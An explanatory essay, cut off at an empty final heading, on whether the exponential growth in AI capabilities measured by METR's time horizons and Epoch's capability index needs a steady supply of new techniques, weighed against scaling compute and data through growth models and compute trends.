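# Does exponential growth in AI capabilities depend on a steady supply of new techniques?

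## What is being measured and what counts as a new technique

By several measures, the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown exponentially for years. The best-known measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tracks the length of programming tasks AI systems can complete about half the time. That length has doubled every few months since 2019. Over the same period, developers changed their methods more than once. At first they improved AI systems mostly by building larger models and training them on more text. Later they chose the text more carefully, trained models on tasks with checkable answers, and let them reason at length before replying. Because the methods behind this fairly regular trend have changed, it is unclear whether the trend would continue without new ones.

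### How developers make language models

The systems behind these trends are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that take in text and produce more text. Developers train them in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing and code. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model for actual tasks. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reasoning model has learned, largely through RL, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress, dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.

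Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model. Reasoning models made inference compute much more important, because the same model can write anywhere from a few hundred to many thousands of words before answering. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line, plus a program that lets it take many steps in a row.

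### Doubling times and the logarithmic chart

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double, however large it already is. Take one that starts at 1 and doubles every six months. It reaches 2 after half a year, then 4, then 8, and stands at 16 after two years. The last half-year added 8 and the first added 1, so on an ordinary chart the line bends upward ever more steeply. A logarithmic chart spaces its vertical axis by multiples: the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 8 to 16, and the same numbers fall on a straight line. In symbols, with T for the doubling time,

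h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T), so log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/T,

which is a line with slope 1/T. Halving the doubling time makes the line twice as steep.

Suppose the quantity doubles every six months and has reached 4 after one year, when a discovery triples it overnight and changes nothing else. This one-time gain moves the line up by about 1.6 doublings, after which it runs parallel to its old course, permanently nine and a half months ahead. If the discovery instead left the level alone but cut the doubling time to four months, it would be a trend break, a lasting change of slope. The steeper line would take 19 months to catch up with the tripled one, so the trend break would look like the smaller discovery for the first year and a half, even though it matters more in the long run.

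### The time horizon

METR's measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can grade. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings it falls back on estimates, which is common for the longest tasks. Agents then try the same tasks, six runs each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

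p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%.

The gap between the two levels can be large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's original estimates for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58 (with natural logarithms), and on that curve a task twice as long as the 50% horizon still has a 40% chance of success. Success therefore declines gradually with task length, and the model fails many tasks shorter than its horizon and completes many longer ones.

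The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not agents, which usually finish several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people used for comparison have little background on the project, so a two-hour task here is closer to two hours for a new contractor than for someone who knows the code. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

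*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the time horizons on METR's chart at the time: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told The New York Times (republished by The Indian Express) that the team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line".

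The trend line's slope depends on where it starts. In January 2026 METR moved from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228 and published doubling times for both suites.

| Models released | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The yearly multiples are calculated from the doubling times. The new suite's figure for the whole period relies partly on old scores, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. The choice of tasks clearly affects the estimated doubling time, but when ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon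 trend*, the estimate changed by less than 10%.

Strictly, then, the series as a whole is not one exponential, because the estimated doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. Any explanation of the growth also has to account for this speed-up, if it is real. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly the older trend went out of date. In January 2026 the trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed 24. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours the next month, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model solved most of the tasks in the suite, and METR now calls any reading above 16 hours unreliable. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),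 reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In the new estimates, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and the early reasoning models, so some of the fast growth of those years may result from how the horizon is measured.

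### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general ability. It can therefore compare models across eras, even when older tests have become too easy to tell new models apart. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. As with degrees Celsius, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so GPT-5 is not 15% more able than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ten-point gain also doesn't correspond to any fixed multiple of speed, accuracy or economic value.

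Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for leading non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. In the data behind that estimate, dated 1 September 2026, the highest score is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June. That is almost exactly on the 14-point-a-year trend, which was at 162 on the model's release date. The previous high was 161.7, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. If the trend continues, it will reach 168 by mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174 for a new leading model.

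If a fixed number of ECI points corresponded to each doubling of METR's time horizon, a straight line on the ECI and a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart could show the same trend in different units. The published figures fit that only loosely. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the index rose 15.6 points while the horizon on METR's new suite rose from 3.5 minutes to 60, or about 3.8 points per doubling. The next doubling, to OpenAI's o3, took 5.3 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly identical ECI scores, yet METR's central estimates for their horizons are 214 and 320 minutes. The error bars on the horizons are wide enough to cover these differences, but converting a score from one scale to the other would still not produce a measurement.

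### Technique or more resources

Here, a technique means any change of method that raises what a given amount of resources achieves. We can test for one by changing the method while holding resources fixed. If a new training recipe matches the old performance with a third of the training compute, it has a compute-efficiency gain of three. Effective compute is researchers' term for actual compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gains, so the two sources of growth add on a logarithmic chart. If compute doubles twice a year and efficiency once a year (invented figures), effective compute doubles three times a year, or every four months. Without new techniques, it would still double every six months.

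OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly separates the inputs to AI research (compute, data, human labour and coding agents) from the process by which researchers turn those inputs into more capable models. In practice, much is hard to classify as one or the other.

Improvements in training data can come from added resources, new techniques, or both. Buying twice as much text of the same kind adds resources. Reweighting the text a developer already owns, with more code and less duplicated web text, is a technique because it yields a better model from the same quantity of data and compute. Commissioning thousands of new expert-written problems for RL involves both, since the idea of training on such problems was a technique, but buying more of them adds resources.

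Gains from longer reasoning also come from both a technique and more compute. A developer who lets an existing reasoning model write ten times as much before answering is using more inference compute without any new technique. But writing ten times as much would have done little for most models of 2022, which had not learned to use the extra words. A technique made the extra compute useful, and the compute then produced much of the gain. If we credit only the technique, we will expect growth to stop unless another arrives, but if we credit only the compute, we will overlook how little it would have helped before the technique was found.

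Whether a new chip counts as a new technique depends on the unit used to measure resources. The chip is a new technique to its designer, but a model developer who counts resources in FLOP sees only a cheaper way to buy them. The sections that follow count in FLOP unless they mention money, so they treat better chips as resources. "No new techniques" therefore means no new techniques in AI itself, and there may still be a great deal of invention in the factories that supply the hardware.

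Sometimes there is no single correct measure of how much a new technique contributed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much progress in algorithms depends on scale, with some new methods emerging only once training compute reaches a new level. Suppose a method halves the compute needed for a small model and cuts it tenfold for a model a thousand times larger. A laboratory that adopts the method before scaling up will record a twofold gain from technique, while one that scales up first will record a tenfold gain. Both measurements are correct, even though the laboratories end up with the same model.

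### Three claims about the growth

Arguments about whether AI progress will last tend to mix up three positions.

The *scaling claim* is that growth would continue without new techniques as long as compute and data keep multiplying, because applying existing methods to more of both is enough. The *renewal claim* is that growth needs new techniques, but they arrive regularly enough to sustain it. The *exhaustion claim* is that recent growth came from one-time gains that are running out, with nothing of equal size to replace them.

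People often move from the renewal claim, that growth depends on new techniques, to the exhaustion claim, that growth will slow, without realizing it. Evidence that today's methods will level off supports both equally. Predicting a slowdown requires separate evidence that the next methods will come late or be weaker. Someone who accepts the renewal claim can consistently expect decades of growth.

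The claims also lead to different expectations for the two years to December 2028. The table assumes that compute keeps growing at its recent pace.

| Claim | The trend | A 2026 training recipe with 2028 compute | What would slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Doubling times hold | Lands on the trend | Slower growth in compute or data |
| Renewal | Doubling times hold on average while methods turn over | Falls short; newer recipes make up the difference | A gap in the supply of techniques, even with ample compute |
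| Exhaustion | Doubling times lengthen | Falls short, and newer recipes do not make up the difference | Nothing further has to go wrong |

The trend alone can't distinguish between the scaling and renewal accounts, since both predict that it will continue. Running the old recipe with new resources would distinguish them, but no developer is likely to spend a 2028 budget on a 2026 recipe just for this test. The evidence will have to come from smaller experiments and from a breakdown of past gains.

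Exhaustion is easier to disprove. Its most plausible form is that the speed-up since 2024 will end and growth will return to its earlier pace. On the ECI, the trend of 14 points a year gives about 169 in early December 2026 and about 197 two years later. At the earlier 6 points a year, the score would reach 181 instead. Epoch AI's range for a single new model is about five points either side of the trend line, so two years should be enough to tell the two growth rates apart. The gap is even larger on METR's measure. Over two years, the time horizon would multiply by 13 if it doubled every 196 days and by about 300 if it doubled every 89 days. But the best models are already near or past the longest time horizons that METR trusts its task suite to measure, so this comparison will need longer tasks than METR now has.

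There is a little evidence on the first of those two years. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against an early exhaustion, because METR said that it had no confidence in the conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

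## How methods that each level off can add up to steady growth

Even if every technique gives one gain and then nothing more, capability can grow exponentially, provided that the gains multiply and new techniques keep coming. If each technique multiplies capability by F and one arrives every T months, then

doubling time = T ln 2 / ln F.

A fourfold gain every 14 months is two doublings, so the doubling time is 7 months. To halve that to 3.5 months, new techniques would have to arrive every 7 months, or each would have to bring a sixteenfold gain at the old pace. Eightfold gains would shorten it only to 4.7 months, because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of the gain.

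On METR's new task suite, the doubling time is 196 days for models released since 2019 and 89 days for those released since 2024. If techniques alone had produced the growth, then by the same formula this speed-up would mean that they began to arrive about 2.2 times as often, or that a typical gain rose from, say, fourfold to 21-fold. But techniques need not account for all the growth. If extra compute and data alone would double capability every 14 months, techniques would only have to double it again in the same 14 months to produce a 7-month doubling time.

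Most real gains are much smaller than fourfold. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every leading AI company regularly finds compute-efficiency gains, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10. He guessed that the total came to roughly fourfold a year, a figure that seems to include better hardware. Reaching that total would take seven or eight of the small gains a year, two of the medium ones, or a tenfold gain every 20 months. A fourfold saving in compute need not mean a fourfold longer time horizon.

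This argument assumes that gains multiply. If each technique added three units of capability instead of quadrupling it, growth would be linear (1, 4, 7, 10) rather than exponential (1, 4, 16, 64). The combined gain from two techniques will be less than the product of their separate gains if they fix the same failures, and can be more if they depend on each other.

### A fixed list of techniques

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, worked out what happens when the number of techniques is limited. They model capability as a product of k technologies, each following a logistic S-curve, with inflection points (where a curve stops getting steeper) spaced evenly at a distance α:

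f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α ≥ 2.

Here x is time and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses to fit time horizons. Their theorem puts upper and lower bounds on f in three periods. Up to x = 0, before any of the curves has reached its inflection, f grows in proportion to e^(kx), to within a factor of five. Between the first inflection and the last, it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

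From x = kα onwards it stays between 1/4 and 1, which is the plateau.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A logistic curve grows at a rate close to 1 well before its inflection and close to 0 well after it, so the product of k such curves starts out growing at a rate of about k and loses about 1 each time another technology levels off. With five technologies and a doubling time that starts at 6 months, the doubling time lengthens to 7.5 months, then 10, 15 and 30, and then growth stops. Ge and colleagues describe the middle period as exponential growth with a shrinking base. On a logarithmic chart, that period would be a line that keeps getting flatter.

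The plateau follows from fixing k in advance. After the last curve has flattened, nothing in the formula can grow, whatever the components stand for. With k = 50 instead of 5, the plateau is ten times further away. Ge and colleagues write that new breakthroughs would be necessary to sustain exponential growth, and they leave it to others to judge whether to expect another as large as reasoning. So the theorem supports the renewal claim, but it supports the exhaustion claim only if we also assume that the list is nearly complete. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of the formula with two technologies to METR's data and projected a plateau, but the next model released exceeded it, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

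In the theorem, a technology that will peak years from now is already speeding up growth today, because a logistic curve grows at its full rate long before its inflection. Growth is therefore fastest at the start, when all k curves are climbing together, and can only slow down after that. Real techniques, however, contribute nothing until somebody invents them. The two-technology version handles this better because it multiplies base ability by one plus a reasoning term, which is zero for models without reasoning.

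### Techniques that keep arriving

Now suppose the list has no end. Each technique raises the logarithm of capability by ln F along an S-curve, and another begins T months later:

ln h(t) = constant + ln F · [σ((t − T)/w) + σ((t − 2T)/w) + σ((t − 3T)/w) + …],

where w sets how long a technique takes to pay off. Every term in the bracket levels off at 1. But in each stretch of T months the whole sum rises by one more unit, so log capability follows a straight line of slope ln F / T, with a ripple on top.

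The size of the ripple depends on how much the techniques overlap. In the earlier example of a fourfold gain every 14 months, the doubling time swings between about 5.8 and 8.7 months if each technique takes 14 months to go from 10% to 90% of its effect. If each takes 28 months, the doubling time stays within 1% of 7 months, a ripple too small to see on any chart of AI models.

As long as new methods kept arriving, a forecaster who looked only at the current one would be right that it was leveling off but wrong every time to predict an overall slowdown. Amodei's account of the switch to reasoning models shows how the growth curves of different methods can overlap. From 2020 to 2023, companies mainly scaled up pre-training. In 2024 they began to scale up RL for reasoning, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains because so little had been spent on it before.

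### What a smooth trend reveals

Techniques don't arrive on a timetable. The simplest random alternative is a Poisson process, in which the chance of an arrival is the same every month, no matter how long ago the last one came. If a period brings n arrivals on average, the standard deviation is √n, so the relative spread in log growth is 1/√n. Compare two ways of getting an average of 16 doublings, or 65,536-fold growth:

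| | 4 gains of 16-fold | 64 gains of about 1.19-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Relative spread of log growth | 50% | 12.5% |
| Range within one standard deviation | 8 to 24 doublings | 14 to 18 doublings |
| Chance of no gain at all in a given quarter of the period | 37% | about 1 in 9 million |

With four large gains, chance alone could decide whether total growth is 256-fold or nearly 17-million-fold. So if growth stays close to its trend line for years, that is evidence that it didn't come from a few large techniques arriving at random times.

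When gains differ in size, the large ones account for most of the unevenness. In an invented mix that uses Amodei's sizes, a period brings on average one tenfold gain, four twofold gains and twenty gains of 1.2 times. The tenfold gain supplies about a quarter of the growth but two-thirds of the variance. Growth from these 25 gains is only about as steady as growth from ten equal ones, with a spread of 32%. A single technique that brings a very large gain should therefore show up in the trend, and reasoning models apparently did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

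Smoothness is much weaker evidence about whether growth needs new techniques at all. Steadily growing compute with no new techniques would also give a straight line, as would a few large techniques that arrive at regular intervals or take years to have their full effect. Each new model also combines many months of small improvements, and error bars as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6 can hide a jump. A smooth trend also doesn't show how many techniques are left to find. If there are only 64 small techniques, the trend will look the same as one with an endless supply until all 64 have been found.

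Historians of technology have tested how randomly major inventions arrive, with mixed results. *Breaking the waves* (2003) tested whether basic innovations cluster in time. It found that yearly counts vary more than a Poisson process would predict, but found no support for regular waves. De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted annual counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They fitted five cycles to only about two centuries of data, in which the longest ones repeat few times, so the finding of excess variation looks safer. If new AI techniques followed either pattern, growth would be more uneven than 1/√n suggests.

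### Whether the next technique will come on time

An obvious objection is that nothing in this arithmetic makes the next technique arrive when the last one flattens. A series of S-curves can have long flat stretches between them, and AI research has been through two "winters", roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, when interest and funding fell. (The winters are hard to see in a chart of how well computers played chess, so a slump in a field doesn't always mean a slump in what its programs can do.)

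One reply is that many groups are searching at once, and a lull in one line of research need not coincide with a lull in another. The 1/√n effect applies here too, but only if the lines are fairly independent. Suppose there are 64 lines, each expected to produce one gain. If their gains are uncorrelated, the spread is 12.5%. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the spread rises to 34%, about the same as for nine independent lines.

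Some evidence suggests that researchers are increasingly working on the same topics. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unevenly the papers' keywords were distributed, using a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when attention is spread evenly and approaches 1 when it all goes to one topic. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, the year of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Of researchers' moves between subfields, 54% ended in AI. Lu and colleagues also counted active "ideas", meaning nouns that keep appearing in at least ten papers a year. The field could sustain more of these after each breakthrough, but the later drop was steeper after the Transformer than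 after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the deep-learning era. They conclude that a big breakthrough uses up the variety that the next one would have come from.

That is a real problem for the argument from parallel attempts, but I would not put much weight on the exhaustion part yet.

 

Nouns in abstracts are only a rough measure of techniques, and companies keep many of their best techniques out of published papers. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim about language models. Capability growth sped up while attention narrowed, so any harm from the narrowing has yet to appear in the trend.

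A better reason to expect new methods to arrive on time is that developers redirect their effort as old ones level off. Suppose an agent fails 90 tasks because it plans badly and 10 because it misuses its tools. Halving the planning failures would fix 45 tasks, while halving the tool failures would fix 5, so developers will work on planning first. As planning improves, tool use becomes the more valuable problem to work on, and people and money move there. Finding the next method becomes more rewarding when the current one levels off, so new methods should arrive at more regular intervals than in a Poisson process. They still aren't guaranteed to arrive, because some bottlenecks stay hard however many people work on them.

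### Search models and growing effort

The remaining reply is that research effort keeps growing. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues informally that later advances may be harder to find, but that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. Economists and physicists have used models that treat research as a search to work out when this should happen.

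In an early model that John Muth proposed in 1986, a manufacturer tries a new production method, chosen at random from a fixed pool, and keeps it only if it is cheaper than the current one. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains why this leads to diminishing returns. Suppose costs in the pool are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the current cost is c. The chance that a new method is cheaper is also c, and when one is, it halves the cost on average. Each improvement therefore cuts the cost by about the same proportion as the one before, but takes about twice as many attempts to find. The expected cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), which is 1/2 after one attempt, 1/4 after three, 1/8 after seven and 1/16 after fifteen.

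McNerney and colleagues extended this to technologies with many interacting parts, where changing one part also changes the cost of others. After many attempts, cost follows a power law:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part and d is the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself. When γd is 3, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure in industrial data.

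If cost falls as a power law in the number of attempts, it falls exponentially over time when attempts grow exponentially. If the cumulative number of attempts doubles every D months, cost halves every γd · D months. With γd at 3, halving the cost every six months would require attempts to double every two months. At constant effort, the cumulative number of attempts would have to grow eightfold for each halving, so a manufacturer who reached some cost after one year would halve it by year eight and halve it again by year 64. In this kind of model, exponential progress depends on both new techniques and growing effort to find them, as it did in semiconductors.

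Krug's *Records in a changing world* reviews the mathematics of record-breaking, which applies to the timing of improvements because a new technique matters only if it beats all earlier ones. If the number of attempts is the same each year, the chance of a record in year *n* is 1/*n*, so records become rarer. If the number of attempts grows by a factor of *a* each year, the chance approaches (*a* − 1)/*a*, which is one in three when attempts grow by 50% a year and one in two when they double. Records then arrive at a constant average rate, although the gaps between them remain random.

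Population growth can be too slow to explain how often records are broken. Krug describes an attempt to explain Olympic records by population growth, estimated at 8% between Games. The formula then gives about a 7% chance of a record in each event at each Games, far below the actual rate. Later researchers instead modelled athletes whose performances steadily improved.

Whether growing effort yields exponential growth also depends on how common exceptional ideas are. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) compares two cases. If idea quality follows a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea is better than x falls as x^(−β). When the number of ideas tried grows exponentially at rate g, the best one then improves exponentially at rate g/β. If idea quality follows an exponential distribution, outstanding ideas are much rarer, and the best one improves only with the logarithm of the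 number tried. Exponentially growing effort then gives linear progress, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Jones shows that combining ideas can restore exponential growth even then. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make more than a million, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows far faster. However, Jones assumes that researchers can evaluate every recipe to find the good ones.

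The two cases differ in how many valuable ideas steady growth requires. With a Pareto distribution, a constant flow is enough, because each valuable idea improves on the last by a similar proportion. The flow has to keep rising in the case of combinations, where the improvements are proportionally smaller. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built the Pareto version partly to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have since risen substantially, which favours combinations. If AI works the same way, its trend could look smoother over time as gains become smaller and more numerous and average out, even though each doubling takes more work.

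These models may overstate how much effort is needed, because most of them keep the pool fixed. McNerney and colleagues note that the inventors in their model try things at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, and that an intelligent designer should do better. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of notes on Kortum's model, shows that with a constant number of researchers and a fixed pool, improvements become ever rarer and growth falls to zero. If the quality of the pool rises in step with the best technique in use, the same number of researchers find improvements at a constant rate and growth stays exponential. Pre-training is at least one clear case of an AI advance that improved the pool, since training models to reason at length worked well only once pre-training had produced strong base models.

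Growing effort doesn't guarantee steady progress either. In simulations by McNerney and colleagues, a technology improves smoothly when several parts are equally hard to improve, because their ups and downs average out. When one part is much harder to improve than the rest, it comes to dominate the total cost, which then stays flat for long stretches and occasionally drops sharply. An AI trend held back by one such bottleneck could stay flat for years and seem to have ended until a technique removed the bottleneck.

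## How far scaling up existing methods explains the growth

Since about 2018, developers have trained the same basic kind of network, the Transformer, with ever more compute, and it has kept improving predictably. The S-curve arithmetic assumes that every technique brings gains for a while and then levels off, but the Transformer has not leveled off so far. If scaling up explained the whole trend, growth would need money and chips but no steady supply of new ideas.

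### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into training it. The usual yardstick is loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower is better. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI published such laws for language models, and in 2022 a team led by Jordan Hoffmann at DeepMind corrected them. The corrected law goes by the name of Chinchilla, a model the DeepMind team trained:

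L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of text fragments it trains on. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited N and D, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. For the best choice, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reduce the law to a single power of training compute C:

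L − 1.69 = (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^(1/6.5).

The avoidable part of the loss is then 0.31 at 10²³ FLOP, 0.22 at 10²⁴ and 0.15 at 10²⁵. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss. If compute grows fivefold every year, avoidable loss falls by 22% every year with no change in method. Each extra FLOP helps far less as compute grows, so progress stays steady only because compute grows exponentially.

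A steady fall in loss does not guarantee that the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. If compute grows exponentially, regular doubling requires the horizon to rise as a power of compute, h ∝ C^γ, and its doubling time is then the doubling time of compute divided by γ. The scaling law does not imply this relationship, so researchers have to look for it in real models.

### How fast compute is growing

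Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The table compares this with other growth rates from Epoch AI. Some of the doubling times are calculated from the yearly multiples.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
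| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× | 6 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Length of training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× | 2.1 years |

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while developers train for longer, use a larger share of the world's chips, or devote more of their own chips to a single run. All of these have limits, so part of the growth in compute comes from one-time gains.

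Training time may be the first input to stop growing. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold.

The leading companies can still take a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies started with 20% and grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double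 its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

Construction time also limits how fast compute can grow. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, building a large data center takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

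Such a slowdown is hard to see in the data so far. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Newly sold computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowing beyond that drop. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would double new computing power every 1.7 years, about four times as long as training compute now takes to double. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after a point between 2027 and 2029.

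### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how such a slowdown might affect METR's trend. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A · C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute a developer spends on experiments, and A is the cumulative efficiency multiplier from techniques. So the horizon depends only on effective compute, and experiments improve the techniques. The exponent β sets how quickly new techniques become harder to find, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps.

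Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a developer divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, and the time horizon is a power of effective compute, then halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

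New techniques still matter in this model, but their supply depends on compute. If the budget for experiments stayed constant, efficiency growth would gradually fall to zero.

To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two open families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share a training method and differ mainly in size. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after a correction for models whose training text was not in proportion to their size. The data cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, and the trend shows some sign of flattening at the top. This is decent evidence, though from only two families, that a fixed method keeps extending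 the horizon as compute grows.

If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects, the model predicts that a one-month time horizon at 50% success will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. METR expected a milder effect in its original paper on the trend, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), because extra investment in algorithms would partly make up for slower compute growth.

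The projected dates no longer fit recent data. One month of work is about 166 hours, which is 3.8 doublings beyond METR's central estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2027 if the horizon doubles every 131 days, and in early 2027 if it doubles every 89 days.

The speed-up is also a problem for the theory that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Under that theory, a fall in the horizon's doubling time from 196 days to 89 would require compute growth to rise from fivefold a year to about 35-fold, and no estimate of training compute shows anything like that. Either the measure exaggerates the speed-up or something other than compute caused it, and the arrival of reasoning models is the obvious candidate. Horizon growth could still be proportional to compute growth from here on, at a higher ratio, but only if the new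 methods improve with compute as regularly as the old ones did.

### How much compute explains among the best models

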